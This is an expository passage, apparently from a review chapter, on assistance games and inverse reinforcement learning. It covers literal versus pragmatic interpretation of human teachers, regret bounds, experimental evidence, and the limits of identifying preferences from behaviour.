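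Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the approximation optimistic and rarely exact in typical POMDPs. It is exact when a single action by the operator reveals her goal. They identify a class of games with this property and find an optimal pair of policies after one round in which the players respond to each other. In their example, the operator and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. She usually has two sensible placements, so she can use each to indicate a different shape. But an operator with three actions cannot identify one of six recipes in a single move.

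### Many short rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid long plans by studying a game of repeated one-step rounds. In each round, the operator sees her current preference and acts, the assistant replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. Only what they have learned carries over to the next round.

With 10 possible preferences and five actions for each player, the operator has 5¹⁰ policies and the assistant has 5⁵, so there are still 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs to choose from. But as in Malik and colleagues' method, we don't need to search through the operator's policies. Once the assistant's replies are fixed, the operator can pick the best of her five actions for each preference. That leaves 3,125 assistant policies, few enough for a computer to check them all, given the rewards and how often each preference occurs. With 20 actions for each player, there would be about 10²⁶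 assistant policies, too many to check.

The assistant's policy gives the operator a menu of options, each pairing one of her actions with the assistant's reply. She picks the option that best suits her current preference. Adding an option helps less when the menu already has many good ones, because it is more likely to duplicate what she could already get. This property, called submodularity, allows efficient algorithms to guarantee a fixed share of the best possible result, even when finding the best result would take too long.

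A music player with five unlabelled buttons shows where the share of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, comes from. The assistant assigns a playlist to each button, and the listener earns 1 if any of them suits her mood. The assistant can add playlists one at a time, always choosing the one that covers the most new moods. Each choice closes at least a fifth of the remaining gap to the best set of five, so after five choices at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the gap is left. As the number of buttons grows, this limit rises towards 1/e, or about 37%, which leaves a guaranteed share of about 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues need a more elaborate algorithm for assistance games in general, but it achieves the same share.

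The music player example also shows why they could not improve on that share. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, in the problem of choosing k sets to cover as many items as possible, guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that any such problem can be written as an assistance game in which the operator's actions are only signals. An efficient algorithm with a better guarantee would imply RP = NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Few complexity theorists expect this. This limit applies to the hardest games, and an algorithm may do much better in others.

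They measure learning by assistance regret:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × total reward of the best fixed pair of policies − total reward earned

The shortfall grows with the number of rounds, T, as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the operator and assistant share a code. The code assigns a sequence of operator actions to each of the assistant's possible policies. If the operator and assistant have five actions each, there are 3,125 policies, and a sequence of five operator actions is enough to identify any of them. The operator can therefore specify the policy she wants, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

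The bounds also depend on the number of actions. If each player has five actions and there is no shared code, the main term after T rounds is 25 × T^(3/4), ignoring constants and logarithms. After 10,000 rounds this is 25,000, but the players could have earned at most 10,000 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing. By the same rough calculation, it becomes informative only after about 390,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so learning could be much faster.

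### What the guarantee assumes

If the assistant can see its reward after each round, it never has to form a belief about θ. It keeps a separate learning algorithm for each of the operator's actions and adjusts its replies according to the rewards they bring. This could work if the reward were something a machine can measure, such as minutes saved. The app can't measure the commuter's dislike of hills, so it would have to ask her for a rating after each trip and would then learn to get good ratings.

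The guarantee also requires that preferences do not react to how the players act. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that learning can fail if an adversary chooses each new preference after studying the players' past behaviour. In their example, the assistant must name the operator's preference, but the operator has one signal fewer than there are preferences. The adversary can keep the players from averaging more than 0.5 per round. With ten preferences, the best fixed pair would have averaged at least 0.9, so the players cannot reach even 63% of that, which is about 0.57. A music app that gradually changes its listeners' tastes also breaks the assumption, but those tastes do not change in whatever way would hurt the app most. The proof rules out a general guarantee when preferences react to the players, but it does not show that assistance must fail in cases like the app.

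Each round is a single step, so the guarantee doesn't cover a drive where one turn determines which turns are available next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions under a fixed preference as an open problem.

The operator's part is the least realistic, because before each round she has to plan again for both players, using all her past preferences. If she doesn't, the assistant's algorithm still has a weaker guarantee that, over many rounds, it will get nearly as much reward as the best fixed set of replies to the actions she actually took. How useful this is depends on how informative her actions are. If a listener presses the same button in every mood, the best the assistant can do is find the one playlist that suits her most often.

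## Should the assistant assume that the person is teaching it?

One listener presses a button on her music player just because she wants to hear a song, while another presses it because she knows the player learns from her. The player receives the same signal from both. To work out what a listener wants, the player needs a model of her that covers why she acts as well as how reliably she picks her best option.

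### Literal and pragmatic readings

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a person who shows a robot how to walk to a goal. The robot knows that it may use the pavement, but not whether it may walk on the grass. When both are allowed, the two routes are equally good. There are four ways to act or interpret here, each building on the one before:

- A literal person simply walks to the goal. If the grass is allowed, she takes each route half the time. If it is forbidden, she takes the pavement.
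- A literal assistant assumes that she is literal. If it starts with a belief of 1/2 that the grass is forbidden and then sees her take the pavement, its belief rises to 2/3.
- A pedagogic person knows how a literal assistant will interpret her. If the grass is allowed, she always walks on it, because that settles the question.
- A pragmatic assistant assumes that she is pedagogic. If it sees her take the pavement, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

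The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where pragmatics is the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Milli and Dragan themselves call the fourth player a pedagogic robot.

A pragmatic assistant learns more than a literal one from a person who is teaching. But if the person is literal and the grass is allowed, she will still take the pavement half the time, and the pragmatic assistant will then become wrongly certain that the grass is not allowed.

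### What people do when they teach

People change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments first published in 2016. In the first, 59 people moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Although reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, people asked to show it to a partner still favoured routes that ruled out the other goals. They took such a route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only trying to reach the goal.

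The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe, worth 0 points, or dangerous, worth −2, which makes eight possible reward functions. Half the participants only collected points. The others also learned that another person would watch their path, use what it showed on a different grid, and add to their bonus. These teachers made detours over several safe colours and walked back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the non-teachers. Both groups earned about the same on their own grids, since extra steps on safe tiles did not lower their score.

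Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the reward functions more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the other paths. So a literal assistant also learns more when the person is teaching, as it did in the grid-world simulation, and a pragmatic reading has to improve on the literal assistant's result.

### A simulated kitchen

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) calculated how much a pair could gain if both players reasoned about each other. They went beyond the fourth level and looked for an equilibrium in which the person's actions suit the assistant's way of interpreting them, and the assistant's interpretation correctly describes how she acts. The person is still Boltzmann-rational, but she counts the assistant's later help in the value of each action.

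The test used a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld, with spinach, tomatoes and bread. The person and the robot can both chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. They score only if they finish the recipe that the person has in mind, and she can't tell the robot which recipe it is.

In one game the person wants soup, but the robot starts out expecting salad. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. On her second turn, she waits. The literal robot assumes that she acts as though it already knew the recipe. Someone who wanted salad could then leave the spinach to the robot, so it still expects salad after she waits. The pragmatic robot expects a person who wanted salad to add the spinach herself to make her goal clear, so it takes her waiting as a sign that she wants soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot finishes the soup.

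Fisac and colleagues also computed the probability of success in games with four recipes, which the robot considered equally likely at the start:

| Simulated person | Literal pair (standard IRL) | Pedagogic person, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, neither pair does much better than picking a recipe at random. At β = 5, the pragmatic pair succeeds more than twice as often as the literal pair. It even succeeds more often than the literal pair does with a perfectly rational person.

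Both the person and the robot differ between the two columns, though. The left column pairs a literal person with a robot that assumes she is literal, and the right column pairs a pedagogic person with a robot that has an exact model of how she teaches. The table has no column for a pragmatic robot with a literal person. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, also found that learning was faster, especially from few demonstrations, when a pedagogic teacher was paired with a pragmatic learner. Their teacher and learner were both simulated robots, and their learner was "pragmatic" in the different sense that it practised recognising its own goals from its own movements.

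### A mistaken belief that she cannot correct

Literal interpretation can fail even when the person is perfectly rational and has only two possible goals. In the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, starting with the person. There are two possible target shapes: a wide one, which needs both new blocks at the side, and a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

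Suppose she wants the wide shape and puts her block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape could start with either block, so a literal person with that goal would also place hers at the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior belief in the wide shape, its new belief is

b ÷ (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b ÷ (1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this value an inference ceiling. One action cannot raise the literal robot's belief above it, however rational the robot assumes her to be. If b is 0.2, the ceiling is 1/3. The robot puts its block at the side only if its belief exceeds 1/2, so it puts the block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. She therefore cannot get the wide shape for any b below 1/3, the prior at which the ceiling equals 1/2.

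The same problem arises whenever every best action for the true goal is also a best action for another goal. If the true goal has k best actions and the other has m, the ceiling is mb ÷ (mb + k(1 − b)), so the robot learns nothing when the two sets of actions are identical.

One round of reasoning about each other removes the ceiling. The pedagogic person considers how a literal robot would reply to each placement, allowing for some errors. Suppose b is 0.2 and the robot chooses its replies by the Boltzmann rule with a rationality parameter of 1. If she starts at the side, it also places its block there with probability 0.34. If she starts on top, it is sure that she wants the tall shape, but it still wrongly adds a second block on top with probability 0.12. Her expected scores are then:

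| Her placement | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She now has a reason to start at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. A pragmatic robot that assumes she follows this reasoning perfectly becomes certain of her goal after one placement, whatever its prior, and completes the right shape.

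This example depends on the robot's assumed errors. If the literal robot always chose its best reply, she would score 0 with either placement when she wants the wide shape and 2 with either when she wants the tall one, so she would have no reason to prefer one placement. With a rationality parameter of 5 for the robot, her advantage from starting on top for the tall shape shrinks from 0.44 points to 0.07. The pragmatic robot must also assume that she reliably acts on such differences. If it models her with β = 1 and keeps its own simulated errors as before, her placing a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape only from 0.20 to 0.31, and it still builds the wrong shape. With β = 5, the belief reaches 0.71.

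Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round is enough in what they call action-separable games. Such a game meets two conditions at the current state and prior:

- after the person has considered the literal robot's replies, each goal has its own best actions, which it shares with no other goal;
- these actions cost nothing, so the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

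In these games, a perfectly rational pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot form an optimal pair, so further rounds of reasoning don't improve their performance. An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions of each player.

The office-supplies game does not meet the second condition, because the operator can lose two cents by showing that she wants a mixture. The six-recipe kitchen does not meet the first, because an action there can narrow down the goals without identifying one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such cases to future work.

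### Which mistake is worse?

The results so far pair a pragmatic assistant with the pedagogic person it expects. Milli and Dragan asked what happens when the assistant is wrong about her. Let H₀ be the literal person, R₀ the literal assistant, H₁ the pedagogic person and R₁ the pragmatic assistant. U is the payoff that both players receive. Their proof has three steps:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because the pragmatic assistant is the best response to the pedagogic person.
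- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because the pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal assistant as the literal person does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because the literal assistant is the best response to the literal person.

It follows that U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁). The pair does at least as well when the assistant takes a teaching person literally as when it wrongly assumes that a literal person is teaching. This holds in every game where both players receive the same payoff, even if the person is not fully rational, as long as her teaching works no worse than her ordinary behaviour with a literal assistant.

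The grass example illustrates the ranking. Suppose walking on the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. The assistant scores 1 for stating the rule correctly, 0 for getting it wrong and 0.8 for asking. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal assistant asks, because a guess would score 0.67 on average, less than the 0.8 for asking. The pragmatic assistant never asks because it is already certain of the rule.

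| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Literal person | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The pragmatic assistant does worst with the literal person, as the proof requires. A designer chooses the assistant but not the person, so the useful comparison is between the assistants in each row. Here, taking a teacher literally loses 0.10 compared with reading her correctly, and mistaking a literal person for a teacher loses the same amount. The pragmatic assistant is therefore the better choice if more than half of the people it meets are teaching. The theorem ranks the four pairs, but deciding which assistant to build also requires evidence about how people behave.

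### Sixty people and eight reward functions

Milli and Dragan looked for that evidence in the coloured-tile experiment, which had recruited 60 people. They used models of a literal person and a pedagogic person that Ho and colleagues had since tuned to match the demonstrations. Each assistant received a path and selected the most likely of the eight reward functions.

When the models generated the paths, the pragmatic assistant inferred the rewards of simulated teachers more accurately than the literal one, as the theory predicts. With paths from real people, the order was different:

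1. literal assistant, people asked to teach;
2. pragmatic assistant, people asked to teach;
3. literal assistant, people simply doing the task;
4. pragmatic assistant, people simply doing the task.

The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so the data do not show that literal interpretation is better for teachers, only that the pragmatic assistant lost the advantage it had in simulation. The literal assistant was ahead with both groups, so this experiment gives a designer no reason to choose the pragmatic one.

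One possible reason is that some of the people asked to teach did not do so. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal assistant's accuracy hardly changed.

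That explanation is incomplete, because the simulated pragmatic assistant was still more accurate than the literal one after the drop. Real teachers must also have departed from the pedagogic model in ways that a mixture of the two models does not capture. Milli and Dragan suspect that literal interpretation is more robust to these unknown departures.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic assistant a more accurate model of the human did not improve its inferences. The model drew each action from the pedagogic policy half the time and from the literal policy otherwise, and it predicted the teachers' paths far better than either policy alone.

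Predicting what someone will do, given her goal, is a different task from working out the goal, given what she does. Milli and Dragan demonstrate this with nine observations, two goals and three actions. In terms of the commuter, the goals could be a flat route and a fast route, and the actions could be turning left, driving straight on and turning right. Two models assign these probabilities to what she did:

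| True goal and action | Times observed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat route, left | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Flat route, straight on | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fast route, straight on | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fast route, right | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts her actions better than Model 2, with the product of the probabilities for all nine actions four times as high. But both models identify her goal correctly the six times she turned, because only someone who wants the flat route turns left and only someone who wants the fast one turns right. They differ over the three times she drove straight on.

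With equal prior beliefs in the two goals, Model 1 gives each of them a probability of 1/2 after she drives straight on. Model 2 gives the fast route 2/3, and she wanted the fast route in two of the three cases. The probability of all the true goals together is (1/2)³, or 0.125, under Model 1 and (1/3)(2/3)², or 0.148, under Model 2. (The paper prints one extra factor of 2/3 in the second product, which would reverse the comparison.)

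Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, so its inferences are less accurate only because the prior treats the two goals as equally common, although six of the nine observations came from the fast route. Model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 2/3 for the fast route, Model 1 would have done just as well on the three ambiguous cases. But other errors could have a similar effect. A model might predict the commuter's speed, which is the same for both goals, very well and be slightly wrong about the one turn that distinguishes them. Over a long record of driving, the accurate speed predictions would improve the model's score, and the error about the turn would barely lower it.

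Developers could fit a human model directly to recover known goals. This is harder because the score for each observation then depends on the probability of the action under every possible goal. They would also need people whose goals they already knew, as in the coloured-tile experiment.

### Does she control the outcome?

In a 2026 reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argued that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does than a literal one, and so gives her more control over the outcome, however accurate the human model is. In the block-building game with b = 0.2, the literal robot makes the tall shape whatever she does, while the pragmatic robot makes whichever shape her first block indicates.

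However, she has to know what her block indicates. A literal person who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide one. These are the average scores with b = 0.2 if 20% of people want the wide shape, everyone is perfectly rational and the robot always chooses its best reply:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1.6 | 2.0 |
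| Literal person | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The pragmatic robot is better on average if more than half of people teach. But if only 1% of people want the wide shape, about 98% have to teach before the pragmatic robot is better. If more than a third want the wide shape, the two robots act identically, because even the literal robot then puts the probability of the wide shape above 1/2 when the person starts at the side.

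Separating the scores by goal gives the reply some support. The literal robot's average of 1.6 comes entirely from people who want the tall shape, and those who want the wide one always score 0. A designer might accept a lower average so that everyone at least has a way to get what they want. Still, the argument rests on a game with two goals and simulated players, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test whether people discover the code. The players could also settle on different codes, as in the office-supplies game, though Fisac and colleagues think people would tend towards the most obvious one, as they often do with each other.

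### People who choose examples for a machine

Some evidence comes from an experiment with people in program synthesis, where a user gives examples and the computer finds a program that fits them. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) had 48 people describe patterns to two robots by placing symbols on a seven-by-seven grid. The literal robot treated every pattern consistent with the symbols as equally likely. The pragmatic robot also considered which symbols an informative person would have chosen for each pattern.

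People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several said they could mark the corners of a pattern and let the pragmatic robot infer its size, whereas with the literal robot they also had to mark the empty squares outside it. People were less efficient with the literal robot than a simulated speaker was, which Pu and colleagues take as a sign that people expect a listener to be pragmatic.

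*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2024) made the approach fast enough for a larger problem by ranking all the candidate programs in advance. Eight people used example strings to describe text-matching rules from a set of 3,500. They succeeded 93.75% of the time with the pragmatic system and 65.63% with a literal one.

The same paper replays examples from earlier experiments through both kinds of system, which comes closer to testing a mismatch. The full pragmatic method found 75% of the grid patterns from examples that people had originally given to a literal system, while the literal system found 64%. For text-matching rules, the figures were 88% and 28%. On examples meant for a pragmatic system, the literal system found only 15% of the patterns and 13% of the rules. The replayed users could not add an example or change their approach when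 a system guessed wrong, so these figures probably exaggerate how much a live mismatch would reduce accuracy.

These results favour pragmatic interpretation more clearly than the coloured tiles do, and the task probably explains much of the difference. Users place each symbol on the grid only to inform the machine, so few of them are the literal kind of person who caused trouble for Milli and Dragan's pragmatic assistant. The commuter's ordinary driving is at the other extreme, because it isn't meant to teach the machine anything.

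### When people know that a machine is learning

Music listening is in between, since people play songs to enjoy them but may also want better recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player and told different groups different things about its algorithm. People who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who heard that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour to recommendation algorithms in daily life. Some ignored songs they liked so they would not get too many similar ones.

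If a listener skips a song she likes because she wants to hear fewer similar ones, a literal algorithm wrongly infers that she dislikes it. But it then recommends fewer similar songs, as she wanted. She skipped the song because she expected a literal reading, so an algorithm that began to interpret her skips differently could undo the effect. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers might do better to make assistants easier to teach than to make their interpretation more sophisticated.

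How many people teach also depends on whether they know that an AI system will learn from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew that an AI system would learn from their decisions changed them to instil the behaviour they wanted in it.

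*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two further experiments in which people could choose whether to read how their decisions would train the system. Most agreed to the training, but most did not read the explanation. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. A longer explanation had about the same effect as a short one. Because the readers had chosen to read, they may have differed from the others in other ways. An assistant that learns from both groups could consider whether someone opened the explanation when interpreting her choices.

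## Do choices contain enough information to reveal preferences?

Suppose an assistant knows exactly how the commuter's goals affect her driving, including whether she is trying to teach it. It has also watched her long enough to know how often she takes each turn in every situation. It may still be unable to work out what she wants, because different reward functions can produce the same driving. If it also has to work out how her goals affect her driving, any reward function fits the evidence.

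### What a correct human model leaves open

If a reward function gives zero to everything, all routes are equally good and anything the commuter does is optimal. An assistant that assumes only that she acts optimally can therefore never rule out that she cares about nothing. The Boltzmann formula rules this out, unless she drives at random, but it allows other trivial answers. For the economists' version of the formula, Rawat and Rust give one that scores each action by the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. If she turns left at the fork 88% of the time, left scores −0.13 and right scores −2.12. These scores reproduce her driving perfectly but only restate how often she takes each turn.

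*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward when a driver takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. If she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, only two kinds of change, alone or combined, leave her behaviour the same.

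One is potential shaping, which assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and then adjusts the rewards:

new reward = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 10 on one bridge and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Driving onto the bridge then adds 9 to the reward. Driving off it one step later subtracts 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, so the two changes cancel. The new rewards look like those of someone who loves reaching the bridge and hates leaving it, but they lead to the same driving as the original rewards.

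The other, S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If the traffic light after a left turn is green half the time, a reward of 2 for either colour has the same average as 4 for green and 0 for red. The commuter chooses only whether to turn, so moving reward between the colours can't affect her choice. Rewards for results that never happen can take any value.

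An assistant that assumes she always takes the best action learns even less, because it sees which action is best in each state but not by how much. Skalse and Abate give the exact condition. A new reward function R₂ has the same best actions as R if we can give each state a number ψ(s) such that

average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] = ψ(s) for every action that is best under R, and less than ψ(s) for every other action.

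The other actions could be worse by any amount. If the commuter always takes the river road, they may find the hill road slightly worse or unbearable.

| Change to the reward function | If she always takes the best action | If she is Boltzmann-rational with a known β |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| S′-redistribution | Same behaviour | Same behaviour |
| Doubling every reward | Same behaviour | Usually different |
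| Making the worse actions worse still | Same behaviour | Different |

A person's mistakes can be useful evidence of her preferences if she makes them in the way the assistant expects. With β = 1, a driver who turns left 73% of the time values turning left 1 unit more than turning right, and one who turns left 88% of the time values it 2 units more. If neither driver ever made mistakes, both would turn left every time, and the assistant couldn't tell from their choices that one had a stronger preference.

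### Using the inferred reward somewhere new

This ambiguity is harmless if the Boltzmann model is correct and the assistant acts in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate proved that, under these conditions, every reward function that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward function.

The guarantee no longer holds when the consequences of actions change. The logarithmic scores give turning left at the fork a high value because of the flat road beyond it, but they assign the whole benefit to the turn itself. If the river road closes, an app using these scores still recommends turning left, just as an app that copied the person's habit would.

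A reward function that fits a person's choices can still give wrong advice after a tiny change in the environment. Suppose turning left is worth 2 more to a driver than turning right, and the light after the left turn is green half the time. A reward function that also adds 1,000 for a green light and subtracts 1,000 for a red one fits her driving equally well, because these amounts average to zero. If the city retimes the light so that it is green 49% of the time, they lower the average value of turning left by 20, and an app using this reward function sends her right.

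Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen whatever behaviour the assistant has observed. If the probabilities of the next state change at all, some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour differ in the new environment by as much as Skalse and Abate's measure allows. The same is true if the discount factor changes, as long as her actions affect what happens next. These are worst cases, and no sensible programmer would include a bonus of 1,000 for green lights, but excluding it takes the programmer's judgement because the driving data doesn't rule it out.

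Researchers usually address this problem by restricting the form of the reward function. In an environment with 1,000 states and four actions, behaviour provides 3,000 independent probabilities, while a separate reward for every state and action would require 4,000 numbers. A weighted sum of minutes, metres climbed and dangerous junctions requires only three weights. Economists sometimes assume instead that they know the reward of one action in each state, which leaves 3,000 unknown rewards. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what people will do under new conditions.

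Another remedy is to watch the same person in different environments. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that two environments can be enough to identify the rewards up to a constant, if actions have different enough consequences in each. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates the different environments itself, much as the assistant in Kleine Büning and colleagues' maze opened different doors. The learner also doesn't try to recover the complete reward function, which can be reasonable because some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the observed behavior.

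### When the human model is unknown too

These remedies all assume that the assistant knows how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including her biases, false beliefs and limited foresight. A human model is a guess about the planner.

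Consider a woman who always takes the stairs at work, although there is a lift:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| To take the stairs | She picks the best option | Takes the stairs | Keeping the stairwell open |
| To avoid the stairs | She picks the worst option | Takes the stairs | Getting her to use the lift |
| Neither matters to her | She follows a habit | Takes the stairs | Nothing in particular |

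Armstrong and Mindermann give the assistant every advantage. It knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every state, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The proof that this isn't enough takes three steps:

1. Pick any reward function.
2. Define a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.
3. This planner and this reward function together reproduce the behaviour exactly.

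Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. The assistant can still form a belief about what she wants, but only if it first decides how likely each planner is. Suppose it considers her equally likely to like or dislike the stairs, and gives a probability of 0.99 to a planner that picks the best option and 0.01 to one that picks the worst. When it sees her take the stairs, its belief that she likes them rises to 0.99. After a thousand more climbs the belief is still 0.99, because she would take the stairs every time whether she likes them and picks the best option or dislikes them and picks the worst. If the assistant had considered the two planners equally likely, its belief would have stayed at 0.50.

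Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how much an assistant can lose through this ignorance. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible loss. Suppose it has to send the woman to the stairs or the lift, and the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If it always chooses the lift, it loses 2 points when she wanted the stairs. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 point on average whichever she wanted, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

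A cooperative game doesn't remove this problem. CIRL supplies the planner by assuming that the operator follows her policy from an optimal pair. Even under that assumption, the office-supplies game had two stable codes, so choosing two staples could mean that she wanted staples or paperclips, depending on the code.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

It seems natural to reject the explanation that the woman wants the lift but perversely avoids it, because it is needlessly complicated. Scientists often follow Occam's razor, preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both.

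Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour. A program that describes any correct pair therefore needs only a short addition to output the behaviour itself. From the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to build three useless pairs:

- a planner that always produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
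- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

All three pairs are nearly as short as the shortest pair. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true pair and make its planner treat high rewards as low ones, we get an opposite pair that has about the same length and produces the same behaviour. Including running time in the measure doesn't solve the problem either.

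However, an explanation that is "nearly as short" can still be much less likely. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the true pair were the shortest of all, such a prior might still favour it strongly. But its lead over its opposite would depend on the programming language. One of the two might be shorter in a language designed around rewards and the other in a language designed around costs, and nothing the woman does on the stairs is evidence for choosing either language.

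Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair of planner and reward function is not close to the shortest, because a realistic planner would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from errors.

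These points show that the true pair is complicated, but the behaviour is complicated too, since any program that reproduces what people pay must reproduce the difference between chocolate and wine. The conjecture holds only if dividing the behaviour into goals and errors takes a lot of extra information. It probably does, because brains are unlikely to keep goals and planning in separate, labelled parts, but nobody has proved it.

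### Revealed preference in economics

Economists faced a version of this problem long before IRL. In Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, from the 1930s and 1940s, a shopper who buys tea when she could have afforded coffee reveals that she prefers tea. To be consistent, she should not buy coffee on another day when she could have afforded the tea. The theory lets economists infer preferences from purchases alone, but only by assuming a planner in which people choose what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this assumption in many cases but object to taking it too far, because someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

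Amartya Sen argued that we can't interpret a choice without knowing the reasons behind it. In an example from 1993, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but takes an apple when there are two. If we looked only at her choices, we would conclude that she prefers having no apple to having one, and also the reverse. She likes apples but is too polite to take the last one. Sen had also argued in the 1970s that people sometimes act out of commitment to others or to a principle, even when they expect to be worse off.

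An observer can make the guest's choices consistent by treating "the last apple" as a different option from "an apple". But if options are described finely enough, any behaviour becomes consistent, and the observer can again explain it with a reward of 1 for whatever she does. The observer has to know something about table manners already to decide which distinctions matter.

### Goal inference with unlimited data

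Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, poses a similar challenge in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an assistant with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The assistant must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers even this "easy" problem wide open.

More data improves predictions, but even a perfect prediction only lets the assistant copy the commuter. If the table shows that she leaves late every Monday and takes the slow river road every day, an assistant that copies her will do both. To do better, it has to know that leaving late is a mistake and the river road is a preference, but both are equally predictable from the table. Christiano therefore calls the model of a person's mistakes "the main affair". Milli and Dragan's nine observations also showed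 that predicting actions differs from inferring goals, though in their case the goals were known and could be used to check the inferences.

Christiano thinks a simple model of mistakes can work in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Christiano also allows that cognitive science might show the question to be badly defined. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

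### What the replies achieve

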